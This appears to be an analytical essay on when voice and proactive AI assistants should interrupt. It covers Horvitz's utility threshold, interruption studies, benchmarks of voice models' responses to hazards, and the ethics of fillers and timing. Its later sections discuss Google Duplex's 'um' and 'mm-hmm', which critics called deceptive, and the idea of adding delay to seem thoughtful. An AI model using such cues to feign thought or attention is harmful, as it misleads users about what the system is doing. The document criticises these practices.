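In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz gave a rule for weighing these two errors. He used it in LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email program Outlook. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked whether the user wanted it, or did nothing. In one mode, it spoke through an animated character and listened for answers such as "sure" or "go away".

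### The threshold

The user either wants help or doesn't, and the assistant either speaks or stays silent, which makes four possible outcomes. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The decision depends on two differences between these numbers:

- B is the gain from needed help. It is the utility of speaking minus the utility of silence when the user wants help.
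- C is the cost of a needless interruption. It is the utility of silence minus the utility of speaking when the user doesn't want help.

If p is the probability that the user wants help, speaking gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. It beats silence when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the assistant should speak when

p > C/(C + B).

Suppose a user is writing an email and the assistant notices that the plumber's phone number is a digit short. If a needless interruption does 1 unit of harm and a useful one does 4 units of good, the assistant should speak if it is more than 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, sure that the user wants to know. If a pan of oil may be about to catch fire, a useful warning might do 99 units of good, which lowers the threshold to 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The assistant should then speak even if 98 out of 100 such warnings turn out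 to be needless.

The threshold for speaking unasked is higher when the user is deep in another task because, as Horvitz points out, an unwanted interruption does more harm then, and it is lower when the user is in a hurry and would suffer more from going without help.

### Asking first, or waiting

Horvitz also considers asking the user first. Asking "Shall I open your calendar?" is usually less disruptive than opening it unnecessarily, but less helpful than opening it straight away for someone who wants it. Asking is therefore best when the user is neither very likely nor very unlikely to want the calendar. It has less of an advantage in speech than on a screen, because a spoken question is already an interruption.

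A voice assistant can instead wait for a better moment. Suppose that by the time the user has sent the email, a needless interruption would cost only 0.2 instead of 1, and that hearing about the plumber's number would still be worth 3.5 instead of 4. Waiting beats speaking now when the saving on needless interruptions outweighs the loss from late help:

(1 − p) × 0.8 > p × 0.5.

This is true when p is below about 62%. Waiting is better than saying nothing when p is above 0.2/(0.2 + 3.5), or about 5%. For the pan of oil, suppose waiting halves the gain to 49.5 and reduces the harm of a needless warning by the same amount as before.

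| | Say nothing | Wait | Speak now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber's number | p below 5% | 5% to 62% | above 62% |
| Pan of oil | p below 0.4% | 0.4% to 1.6% | above 1.6% |

These numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Waiting is the better choice in a wide range of situations if the help will be just as useful later, but in very few if the help will lose its value.

LookOut also waited before offering help. Horvitz timed several users and found that they wanted more time to read longer messages before accepting help, up to a point. If a user responded to LookOut's question with "hmm" or "uh", it gave them more time. If no answer came, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

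By waiting, an assistant can also find out that nobody needs its help. Suppose someone in a meeting misstates a figure, and the group corrects half of such slips within two turns. Using the original values, a gain of 4 for a needed correction and a loss of 1 for an unneeded one, correcting every slip at once gains 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1, or 1.5 on average. Waiting and correcting only the remaining slips is better if a late correction is worth more than 3, three quarters of its original value.

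### What a badly timed interruption costs

*If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) measured the cost of interruptions by having 16 students edit text, summarise short videos and search for publications. In most trials, a news story filled the screen partway through the task, and the student had to choose a headline for it. The story was unrelated to the task, so the ratings measure the cost of the interruption (C) without any benefit (B).

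Twenty-five other people had watched recordings of the tasks and marked where one step ended and the next began. The researchers used these marks to predict good and bad moments to interrupt. For example, a good moment came just after a student finished a correction, and a bad one came in the middle of the video.

The students rated the program 43% more respectful when it interrupted at the good moments than at the bad ones. The paper also reports a 56% difference in annoyance, but describes it both as a fall from the bad moments and as a rise from the good ones, and a 56% rise is the same as a 36% fall. Compared with random moments, the good moments significantly reduced only the sense of time pressure. The experiment therefore supports avoiding the worst moments more strongly than it supports searching for the best.

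The timing of the interruption made no significant difference to how long the tasks took. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, say that interruptions typically do slow people down and cause errors, and that delaying interruptions until a better moment reduces the harm. Bailey and Konstan (2006) suggest this is because people who finish one task free up attention that they haven't yet committed to the next. The boundary between two tasks is a little like a transition-relevance place, though a user working silently gives an assistant fewer clues that one is coming.

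### What people do with help they didn't ask for

Programmers are convenient to study because a code editor records what they do. In *Assistance or Disruption?*, Pu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave 18 programmers three versions of an AI assistant, one that only responded to them and two that also offered help unasked. The programmers took up 212 of 398 such offers (53%), ignored or missed 138 (35%) and found 48 (12%) disruptive. If ignored or missed offers did no harm, offering help was worthwhile overall unless a disruptive offer did more than 4.4 times as much harm as one that was taken up did good.

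But accepting an offer doesn't prove it helped. The programmers took about the same time to finish their tasks with all three versions. They rated the responsive version 1.6 out of 7 for disruption, and the other two 4.6 and 3.8.

Programmers in a study by Pu and colleagues said that when they stopped typing, they were often thinking hard and wanted to try to solve the problem themselves first. The researchers had treated inactivity as a sign that a programmer had attention to spare, and a silence timer relies on much the same mistaken assumption. Programmers welcomed offers more after a clear action, such as running the program. They experienced 18 disruptions while writing code but only four while debugging it.

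In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional developers over five days of normal work. An AI assistant made 229 unprompted offers. Developers opened 52% of the offers that came just after they had committed changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history). They opened 31% and dismissed 62% of those that came just after they had rejected one of the AI's edits. One developer said these offers felt "like advertisement".

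Timing alone may not explain the difference. After a commit, the assistant offered to review the work, whereas after a rejected edit it offered more of something the developer had just turned down. Developers took 45 seconds to respond to unasked suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for ones they had requested, but the unasked suggestions were more often ready to apply with a click. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, so those who opened an offer did not necessarily trust it.

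Good advice can come at a bad time. *Oops, Not Now* (2026) reports on a game assistant that commented after each move. Four of the ten players objected to the unrequested comments, but rarely to their content. One complained of getting feedback on every change before they had finished making changes. Some of these players liked the assistant's explanations when they had asked for them.

In all these studies, the offers appeared on a screen, where a user can put off reading them. A spoken offer is harder to ignore, so a voice assistant probably needs to be more selective than these figures suggest.

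According to *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), studies of smart speakers also show that how much people welcome an unprompted remark depends on its timing and usefulness, what they are doing, who else is there, and how much initiative they like an assistant to take.

Reminders can be very welcome. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) followed one person with Down syndrome for nine months, during which Amazon's voice assistant gave 1,350 prompts that called for some action. The person completed the task after 1,280 of them (95%), including all 270 reminders to take medication, and often answered Alexa aloud before starting. The study had only one participant and no comparison period without reminders, so it can't show how many of these tasks the person would have done anyway. It does show that frequent unrequested speech can stay welcome when it comes at expected times and serves a purpose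 the listener shares.

### Needing help without wanting it

Horvitz's p is the probability that the user has a particular goal, but a student with a misconception may badly need help without wanting it. *Exploring Visual Access and Proactive AI Tutoring for Handwritten Mathematics* (2026) cites research showing that students often don't ask for help when they need it, or use help to avoid thinking, for instance by requesting hints until the answer appears. An assistant that waits for signs that the user wants help may therefore stay silent when B is largest.

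*PRISM* (2026) estimates how likely the user is to need help and how likely they are to accept it. The assistant speaks if acceptance is likely enough, and the threshold is higher when the user probably doesn't need help.

*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that tried to detect directly when people needed help. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while sensors tracked their mouse movements and the sweat on their fingers. When the readings suggested that someone was struggling, a pop-up offered an explanation from a language model. The system adjusted its threshold for offering help after each question. The threshold dropped sharply if the system had offered nothing and the person got the answer wrong, and rose sharply if the person had declined help and got the answer right.

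Participants answered 62% of questions correctly under these rules, 55% when the threshold changed at random and 51% when the rules were reversed. But they also accepted more explanations under these rules, about ten in 20 questions instead of six or seven, so some of the improvement may come from more help rather than better timing. The system also knew the right answers, which an everyday assistant usually doesn't.

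### Whose costs, and who sets them?

LookOut let users enter their own utilities or set the thresholds directly. Probably few people could say whether a needless interruption is a quarter or a tenth as bad as missing help, and those who could would disagree. One developer in Kuo and colleagues' study wanted a review after every commit, while another found even dismissing the offers annoying.

An assistant can try to infer these costs from what users accept, but *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) warns against maximising acceptance. An assistant could raise its acceptance rate by offering only trivial help that is easy to accept and never mentioning awkward errors. The paper's framework also adds interruption and privacy costs to Horvitz's rule, and counts a long-term benefit only if the user endorses it. Under that condition, a tutor could sometimes interrupt a reluctant student who wants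 to learn, but could not decide for the student what is worth learning.

The drawbacks of speaking unasked may also differ between cultures. None of the experiments with programmers, quiz-takers or game players compared cultures, so they can't show whether a remark that seems helpful in one country would seem presumptuous in another. A national average would probably be a crude guide anyway, since even the American listeners in Hilton's study disagreed about the same overlaps. Horvitz asks for courtesies that match social expectations, so a designer has to find out what the assistant's users expect.

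In a group, a remark may help one person and inconvenience the others. Suppose a remark in a meeting of six would benefit one person by 4 units and inconvenience each of the other five by 1. Speaking would then produce a net loss of 1 unit, even if the assistant is certain that the one person wants to hear it, so a private message would be better.

In *Jarvis*, Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that joins a video meeting with a document it has read beforehand, and speaks up when the group misses or misstates a fact that the document can settle. Oh and colleagues point out that a spoken remark takes up everyone's time and displaces whoever might have spoken next. Jarvis therefore gives the group a few turns to correct itself, since conversation analysts have long found that speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes. It then waits for an opening, and stops at once if someone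 talks over it.

In simulated meetings, the assistant Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of 720 cases where the participants had corrected themselves. In live meetings with 23 people, 163 of its 164 remarks were at least partly correct, and 85% came within two turns of the problem. Yet when the participants had to choose, they preferred a version that raised a hand on screen and waited to be called on. A raised hand takes up no speaking time and the group can ignore it, but it would be a poor way to give an urgent warning, such as for a fire.

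### When users stop listening

Horvitz's rule treats each interruption separately, but a false alarm can also reduce the value of later warnings. Suppose the 1% threshold leads to weeks of needless warnings about the pan, and the user comes to act on only one warning in ten. The expected gain from a correct warning then falls from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold rises to about 9%.

Some evidence suggests that annoyance has this effect. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who expected unrequested interventions to be annoying were less willing to accept an AI tutor that watches them work, and those who expected the tutor to adapt to them were more willing. These are associations between survey answers, so they don't show what students would do after a month of false alarms.

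Unwarranted offers of help can easily outnumber useful ones. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models that used records of people's computer activity to determine when to offer help. One small model caught 99% of the moments that called for help, but only 15% of its offers were warranted. If a warranted offer gains 4 points and an unwarranted one loses 1, each offer would lose 0.25 points on average. When a separate program, trained on patterns of activity, determined when to call the language model, 57% of offers were warranted and the system still caught 97% of the moments. Each offer would then gain 1.85 points on average.

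A limit on interruptions gives some protection when the estimates are poor. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives an assistant a fixed question budget for each session, and questions that are demanding or unlikely to be useful use up more of it. It weighs the user's attention by how much worse a result the user would accept to avoid being asked. A budget suits clarifying questions better than hazard warnings, because an assistant that had used up its budget on trivial matters could not warn the user about a fire.

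### The cost of listening all the time

An assistant can't judge when to speak unasked unless it is already monitoring what is happening. The desktop assistant that Liu and colleagues describe checks the user's recent activity every 15 seconds by default, and most of these checks may lead to nothing. A voice assistant has to process the whole conversation around it to catch a misstated figure.

Horvitz's threshold can't account for the privacy the user loses to listening, because that loss is the same whether or not the assistant speaks and whether or not the user wants help. Subtracting the same amount from all four utilities leaves B, C and the threshold unchanged. Whether to listen is therefore a separate decision. If an assistant's unasked remarks add 2 units of utility an hour, the user should leave it on only if an hour of listening reduces utility by less than 2 units, including the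 loss to visitors, who may get none of the benefit.

Smart glasses raise the same problem in public. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for glasses that offers information such as bus times and price comparisons. It leaves low-power sensors running and uses the camera heavily only when the user seems likely to need help. This is meant to save power, but it also limits how much the camera records.

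In one study, twenty people rated an assistant's suggestions for situations they had recorded earlier, and 75% said the suggestions weren't intrusive. They might have been less tolerant if the suggestions had arrived while they were busy. They disliked other systems that asked whether they needed help, and preferred to be given the information directly. On average they were willing to wait 2.8 minutes for it, which would give an assistant plenty of time to let a conversation finish.

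To protect privacy, Yang and colleagues suggest processing data on the user's devices and using lights or sounds to alert bystanders. A light lets a stranger on the bus know the glasses are sensing, but gives that person no way to refuse.

*Proactive Service Agents* treats permission as a condition that no benefit can outweigh. This is stricter than subtracting a penalty for lost privacy, because a gain of 99 would exceed most penalties. It also means a user who switches the microphone off for the evening will get no warning about the pan of oil.

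## Can current models tell when they should speak up?

Suppose the microphone is on and a user at the stove says, "The oil's caught fire, so I'll throw some water on it, and then I'll start the rice." Under Horvitz's threshold, an assistant should break in even if it is only slightly sure the user wants to know. To do that well, it has to notice that water on burning oil is dangerous, judge that the danger warrants speaking before the user has finished, and say something useful, such as "No water, put the lid on."

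A test that only counts how often a model speaks up doesn't measure whether the model noticed a reason to speak. An assistant that stays silent may have noticed nothing, or it may have noticed a problem and left the user to handle it. One that talks constantly will sometimes talk during an emergency it hasn't noticed.

### Changing one sentence

Peng and colleagues wrote 40 English monologues about everyday topics, typically about 50 seconds long, and had synthetic voices read them. Each monologue has a trigger sentence that comes in ten versions, while the rest of the text stays the same:

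- a neutral remark
- a direct question to the model
- the same request phrased as a statement
- a rhetorical question
- a search for a forgotten word
- a false claim credited to an authority
- a repeat of the previous sentence
- an announcement that the speaker is about to do something dangerous
- "that's all from me", after which the speaker carries on
- a neutral remark followed by 1.5 seconds of silence

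In every version except the last, the speaker immediately continues talking. The researchers also shortened all pauses between words to 0.12 seconds or less, so that a model couldn't mistake an ordinary pause for an opening. They counted a model as taking the floor if it started to say at least four words within four seconds of the end of the trigger.

They tested seven configurations from five model families. The table gives the percentage of trials in which six of them took the floor.

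| Model | Neutral | Question | False claim | Hazard | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 7 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| PersonaPlex | 10 | 34 | 7 | 16 | 83 |
| PersonaPlex with extra turn-taking training | 1 | 21 | 2 | 4 | 56 |
| VoiceChat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Raon-SpeechChat | 42 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 68 |

The seventh, a version of Moshi with extra turn-taking training, spoke after 15% of questions and 18% of silences, but after only 1% of false claims and 1% of hazards.

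The neutral column is the baseline for the others. Raon-SpeechChat spoke after 42% of hazards, the highest rate, but it also spoke after 42% of neutral remarks. In all seven configurations, false claims and hazards changed the rate by at most six percentage points from the neutral baseline. Direct questions raised it by 8 to 24 points in the Moshi and PersonaPlex models, while rhetorical questions hardly raised it, so these models seem to respond to being asked something and not just to the form of a question.

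Silence after a false claim isn't always a mistake, though silence after a hazard is harder to defend. People often leave speakers to correct their own false claims, and Peng and colleagues give no figures for human listeners hearing the same monologues.

### More room, and permission

The models might have detected the problems but lacked either an opening or permission to mention them. Peng and colleagues tested both explanations on Moshi and PersonaPlex.

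The researchers added 1.5 seconds of silence after the trigger to give the models a chance to speak. PersonaPlex then spoke after 79% of false claims and 82% of hazards, but also after 83% of neutral remarks. Moshi spoke after 21% of false claims and hazards, compared with 12% of neutral remarks, the only clear sign in these tests that content made a difference. When the researchers restored the natural pauses, the response rates for false claims and hazards differed from the rate for neutral remarks by at most four percentage points.

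When the speaker began by asking the model to interrupt if it heard anything wrong, Moshi spoke after 8% of false claims and 11% of neutral remarks, and PersonaPlex after 10% and 9%. When the speaker made a similar request about unsafe actions, both models spoke after 7% of hazards and 6% of neutral remarks. Peng and colleagues note that these results fit the low compliance found in *Instruct-FD* (2026), a test of whether speech models follow instructions about turn-taking.

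Moshi and PersonaPlex choose a piece of text every 80 ms, either part of a word or a filler that stands for silence, so the researchers could measure how close each model came to speaking even when it stayed silent. Over the two seconds after a direct question, the probability of a word rose by 13 percentage points in Moshi and 7 in PersonaPlex. After a false claim, it fell slightly in both. So neither model came close to correcting the claim, though either could still have detected the error in a way that did not affect whether it spoke.

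### Ten seconds to answer

In a separate experiment, the speaker stayed silent for ten seconds after the trigger. PersonaPlex spoke almost every time, and Moshi spoke after 85% of questions and 48% of hazards. Another language model then judged the replies.

| Of the replies to... | Share that... | Moshi | PersonaPlex |
|---|---|---|---|
| a direct question | addressed it | 74% | 82% |
| a false claim | challenged or corrected it | 14% | 15% |
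| a hazard | gave a warning or a safer alternative | 4% | 7% |

Most of the other replies to false claims and hazards continued the topic, and some went along with the false claim. When given a turn to speak, PersonaPlex addressed the speaker's search for a forgotten word in only 36% of its replies, although it had also seemed to detect these searches because it spoke up more often during them.

Better timing alone would therefore do little for these two models. PersonaPlex spoke after every hazard in this experiment but gave a warning only about 7% of the time. The models probably failed to detect the danger in most cases, since nothing prevented them from mentioning it, but the experiment can't rule out that they detected it and talked about something else.

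This experiment didn't include the other configurations. The whole study covers mostly open models and none of the leading commercial voice assistants, which may well understand more of what they hear.

### What commercial systems do

*FLEXI* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025) includes emergencies in which a model should interrupt the user. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Live never interrupted, but its eventual replies scored 2.19 out of 5 for recognising the emergency, the highest of the four systems tested. Moshi interrupted in 39% of the emergencies and scored 0.81. Ge and colleagues attribute the open models' interruptions mainly to faulty turn-taking, and suggest that Gemini favours polite listening. But Gemini scored less than half marks for recognising emergencies, so politeness can explain only some of its silence.

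Newer commercial systems also rarely interrupt. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested several in September 2026 on situations where the user was struggling or about to do something unsafe, such as texting while driving. It recorded whether each system interrupted and whether what it said dealt with the problem. The following counts, out of 400 situations, are calculated from the paper's percentages.

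| System | Cut in | Cut in usefully |
|---|---|---|
| Moshi | 270 | 0 |
| Freeze-Omni | 102 | 20 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 | 35 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash-Realtime | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 7 | 1 |
| Grok Voice | 0 | 0 |

Freeze-Omni, an open model, interrupted usefully more often than the other nine systems tested, but it did so in only 5% of the situations. GPT-Realtime-2.1 interrupted twelve times in the safety situations, but at least half of those interruptions began 1.9 seconds or more before the danger was clear, so they can hardly have been responses to it.

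The scoring may make systems that are cautious about interrupting look worse than they are. Dong and colleagues shortened the safety scripts to end at the point where the danger becomes identifiable, and they count an interruption only if it starts at least a second before the user's speech ends. A system that waited for clearer evidence of danger could have missed that deadline.

*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) found a similar weakness with a different method. In 50 scenarios where a risk gradually emerged from what someone was saying, GPT-Realtime-2.1 responded within the right period 20% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live 21%. About 60% of the replies they gave had suitable content. By comparison, Moshi and PersonaPlex gave a warning in only 4–7% of their hazard replies, though the scenarios and scoring differ. This suggests that commercial systems can often produce a suitable reply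 but have more trouble starting one when it is needed.

GPT-Realtime-2.1 did much better when it watched someone carry out a task on video. It had a standing instruction, and it responded to every mistake on time. Either the instruction or the video could explain the difference. If it was the instruction, users could get warnings from a commercial system just by asking for them in advance, which hardly worked with Moshi and PersonaPlex. Playing Peng and colleagues' monologues to the commercial systems, with and without permission to interrupt, would help settle this. None of these tests included GPT-Live, OpenAI's newest voice system.

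### When models speak too much

Models can also make the opposite mistake. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *From Reactive to Proactive*, introduced ProVoice-Bench, a set of 1,182 synthetic recordings, some of which call for a response and some of which don't. It has four tasks:

- Intent: offer to do something that the user has implied but not requested.
- Topic: speak only if someone mentions a subject the user named earlier.
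- Sound: speak only on hearing a sound the user named, such as an alarm.
- Fact check: correct the user when they contradict information on their phone, such as the time of an appointment.

In the topic and sound tasks, the user has already decided what should prompt the model to speak, so the model only has to detect it and speak up. In the intent and fact-check tasks, the model has to decide more of this itself.

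Among the open models tested, the best chose correctly between speaking and staying silent 79.3% of the time. The main error was speaking when nothing called for it. Step-Audio-R1 responded to 94% of the recordings that needed a response, but also to 87% of those that didn't. When it reasoned before answering, it responded to only 29% of the recordings that didn't need a response, and still responded to 88% of those that did.

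The best model in Xu and colleagues' study, Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, made the right choice about when to speak 78.7% of the time. Its responses scored 75.9% on a scale that gives nothing for a wrong choice, so it lost less than three points because of what it said. Xu and colleagues conclude that there is a fundamental gap between knowing when to speak and knowing what to say, but this model's results show little sign of one.

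ProVoice-Bench doesn't score when a model speaks. *When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies that timing by itself. Its 89 participants held 35 typed group chats, then wrote 384 messages containing facts that would have helped. The members of each group marked the best turn for each message and the range of acceptable turns. The resulting test, PITCH, gives a model the finished message, so the model only has to choose when to send it and doesn't have to notice a need or find anything to say.

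| Who chose | Matched someone's best turn | Too early for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Models, deciding live | 19.0% | 46.4% |
| Outsiders, deciding live | 23.7% | 39.7% |
| Models, after reading the whole chat | 57.8% | not given |

The models' figures are averages over 28 configurations of 15 models, including commercial ones. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched someone's best turn 32.8% of the time when deciding live. The average model scored lower than human outsiders, but the difference could be due to chance because the human sample was small. Wang and colleagues report 192 human placements in one part of the paper and 331 in another, and even the larger number leaves a margin of error of nearly five points either way.

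Members of the same group picked the same best turn only 41% of the time, so a model shouldn't be expected to get near 100%. Members agreed much more on which turns were acceptable, and one member's chosen turn fell within another's acceptable range 76% of the time. The models' live choices fell within a member's range only 34.5% of the time.

Models speak too early partly because they must decide repeatedly whether to speak. Suppose the right moment is turn 26, and a model has a 1-in-40 chance of wrongly speaking at each earlier turn. Its chance of staying silent through the first 25 turns is 0.975²⁵, or about 53%, so it speaks too early about 47% of the time. An assistant that listens all day faces many more such decisions.

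The models' written reasoning suggests that they interrupt too soon partly because they rarely consider waiting. When they decided to speak, 92.8% of their justifications were about the message being relevant at that point, and only 0.14% considered whether to wait.

These results probably differ from the near-silence of the commercial voice systems because the tests present the decision differently. In PITCH, the model already has a helpful message and must answer yes or no at every turn. A voice model has no message ready and hears a person who is still talking, which in most of its training was probably a reason to keep quiet. So neither kind of test alone shows a model's general tendency to speak up.

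### Splitting up the decision

Jarvis, the meeting assistant, does better than the voice models by splitting the decision into steps. One call to a language model checks each turn for a question or mistake that the shared document could settle. A second call checks whether the group has already dealt with it. A simple program then lets Jarvis speak only if the problem has come up twice and nobody has resolved it.

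In simulated meetings, Oh and colleagues found that Jarvis responded to 90.6% of unanswered questions and 76.9% of uncorrected false statements. At least 95% of these responses were correct or partly correct. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of the cases where speakers corrected themselves. Without its waiting steps, that fell to 16%, and it usually spoke before they had the chance.

Jarvis's main error is staying silent when it should speak. It missed 169 questions and 166 false statements. Of the false statements, 117 were facts taken from a different paper, which it had no way to look up. In 155 of the 335 misses, the checking step found no problem, which is a failure to notice. In another 44, Jarvis noticed a false statement, waited for it to come up again and never returned to it, which is a failure of judgement. Oh and colleagues say that none of the misses was a failure of comprehension,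 because Jarvis had the answer and decided not to speak, but that seems too generous given the 155 cases where it found no problem.

With real people, Jarvis responded to 84 of 107 questions or gaps in knowledge, 52 of 84 planted errors (62%) and 19 of 32 accidental errors (59%). The similar rates for the two kinds of error suggest that the planted ones weren't unusually easy to catch. But Jarvis always has a document that defines what counts as a mistake, which someone cooking dinner doesn't usually provide.

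### Which ability each test isolates

| Test | Noticing a problem | Judging that it warrants speech | Saying something useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | Not separated from judging | Not separated from noticing | Scored once the model has the floor |
| Ge and colleagues | Partly, from later replies | Partly, from interruptions | Not scored separately |
| Xu and colleagues | Not separated from judging | Scored as a choice to speak or not | Scored after a right choice |
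| Wang and colleagues | Not needed | Isolated, as a choice of moment | Not needed |
| Oh and colleagues | Visible in the system's logs | Visible in the system's logs | Scored separately |

Noticing is the hardest of the three to isolate in a voice model, because a single network does everything and keeps no log of the problems it has found. A test could stop a monologue just after the hazard and ask the model whether the speaker had mentioned anything unsafe. If the model said no, it probably hadn't noticed. A correct answer would be weaker evidence that it had, because the question prompts the model to look for a danger, and a person who is cooking wouldn't ask it.

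## Should an assistant copy human timing, and whose?

Scoring an assistant's timing requires a standard of good timing, and the usual standard is what people do. But a machine's "mhm" or "um" may suggest attention or thought that isn't there. People's timing also varies so much that a developer has to choose whom to copy.

### The case for familiar signals

Users already know how to interpret human timing, so they don't have to learn anything new when an assistant copies it. OpenAI defends GPT-Live's "mhmm" and "got it" on these grounds, saying they let users know it is following along. Leaving such signals out isn't neutral, because people interpret silence too. Listeners more readily excuse a slow "yes" in a foreign accent, so they may be less patient with an assistant that sounds like a native speaker than with one that sounds foreign. Hindi speakers may still show GPT-Live some patience,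 because it spoke Hindi with a heavy American accent in a live demonstration, according to eWeek's *GPT-Live Explained*.

Human signals can also work better than mechanical ones. *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025) tested virtual characters that took 4 or 6.5 seconds to answer. People rated the response time better when the character used conversational fillers, while loading icons and sounds made no significant difference. Of 54 participants, 35 ranked the fillers first. But the fillers didn't significantly improve how engaging or competent the character seemed.

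### When a delay looks like thought

People interpret familiar signals in the usual way even when they come from a machine, and that interpretation can be wrong. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 Americans do writing and advice tasks with a text chatbot that started each reply after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The model was the same throughout, and the program held back each reply until the set time.

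People who waited 9 seconds rated the replies more thoughtful than people who waited 2 seconds did (6.09 against 5.76 out of 7) and more useful (6.44 against 6.19). The two groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the information. Of the 140 people who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing.

*Watching AI Think* (2026) found something similar with chatbots that displayed their "thinking". Users of an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to think about them. Users of one that presented itself as an expert said they trusted its suggestions more. These users also saw the thinking displayed, so it is unsettled whether delay itself raises trust. Both experiments used text, and nine seconds of silence in a spoken conversation would probably seem like a fault.

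When an assistant pauses because it is working, people who take the pause as a sign of work are right. Adding a delay to seem thoughtful misleads them and wastes their time. Based on Tan and colleagues' figures, a company could slightly improve its ratings by slowing down a fast model, without improving its answers.

### What "um" and "mhm" suggest

The best-known dispute about this began in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephoned businesses to make bookings. In one recorded call it booked a haircut, saying "um" and "mm-hmm", and the person at the salon didn't seem to realise the caller was a machine. Critics called this deceptive. Google's engineers said the fillers were a natural way to signal that the system was still processing. Within days, the company promised that Duplex would identify itself.

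Telling people that the caller is a machine answers only half of the complaint, because they can still take "um" to mean that it is searching for words. If a reply is on its way, the filler correctly signals a wait but suggests the wrong reason for it. Saying "I'm checking the calendar" would fill the same silence truthfully.

An assistant's "mhm" raises a similar problem. A person's "mhm" leaves the floor with the speaker and also suggests that the listener is following or even sympathises. Any assistant that keeps listening can honestly use "mhm" to leave the floor with the speaker, but whether the sound honestly signals that the assistant is following or sympathises depends on what produced it.

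Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, built an avatar that said "mhm" on a partly random timer. It responded about every seven seconds while the user was speaking, regardless of what the user said. Thirty-six people aged 18 to 25 talked with it about stressful situations in three sessions. While listening, the avatar stood still in one session, nodded in another, and both nodded and said "mhm" in another.

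One participant said the "mhm" sounds made it feel as if the avatar was "actually listening". The language model behind the avatar did respond to people's words afterwards, but how often the avatar said "mhm" didn't depend on what they were saying. Another participant found the avatar more synthetic when it made these sounds, "since I knew this wasn't honest feedback". Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, so disclosure hadn't removed the objection.

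The sounds also brought little benefit. Ratings of rapport, empathy and engagement didn't differ significantly between the three versions. Fourteen people preferred the nodding avatar, 12 the still one and eight the one that nodded and said "mhm", while two noticed no difference. Gedeus and colleagues acknowledge that well-timed sounds might have done better. The participants also pressed a button to end each turn, so they didn't need an "mhm" to know it was still their turn.

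A person's "mhm" is some evidence of attention, even though people also say it while thinking about something else, because it tends to stop or come in the wrong place when attention wanders. Expecting the same of an assistant does not hold it to a higher standard. If a timer triggers the assistant's "mhm", the connection to attention is lost. A developer could test for this by playing the assistant nonsense with the melody of ordinary speech. If it says "mhm" as often as before, its "mhm" is no evidence that it is following.

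### Does fluent timing make people dependent?

One worry is that an assistant with good timing feels like company, and that some users will come to depend on it emotionally. OpenAI warned of "emotional reliance" and "misplaced trust" when it gave ChatGPT a more lifelike voice in 2024, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI Warns ChatGPT's Voice Mode Could Make Us Emotionally Reliant On AI*. OpenAI now says that GPT-Live is an assistant and not a companion.

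OpenAI's system card for GPT-Live includes scores for emotional reliance. Higher is better.

| Prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From real users' recordings | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

The fall from 0.88 to 0.82 isn't statistically significant, but it is a little surprising, because OpenAI built that test around cases the older models had handled imperfectly, which should favour a new model. The company says real recordings often include longer histories and more persistent users, so the large gains on synthetic prompts may not carry over to them.

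Neither set of prompts tests timing. OpenAI's earlier system card for GPT-5 defined the emotional-reliance score as a check that the model produces no disallowed content about unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT. For the real recordings, the company transcribed the user's audio, generated a response and graded it for safety. A response can pass that check on its wording even if its pauses and murmurs make it feel like a close friend's.

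Evidence that voice deepens attachment is also mixed. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a randomised trial by Fang and colleagues in which people were most emotionally engaged, and disclosed the most about themselves, when they used a chatbot by text. This counts against the assumption that speech makes people dependent. But the trial came before GPT-Live, so it can't show the effect of more fluent timing.

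To find out, someone would have to keep an assistant's words the same and vary its timing over weeks or months. Gedeus and colleagues kept the language model and its instructions the same, but their sessions averaged seven and a half minutes. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review, warns that ratings from short sessions don't predict how a relationship develops. OpenAI has promised longer-term monitoring of emotional reliance, which could help if it compares users whose assistants have different timing.

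For now, the reliance argument justifies caution about sympathetic murmurs in emotional conversations. It is a weak reason for an assistant to answer late or interrupt people, because that would also make it worse at routine tasks such as setting a timer.

### One default for everyone

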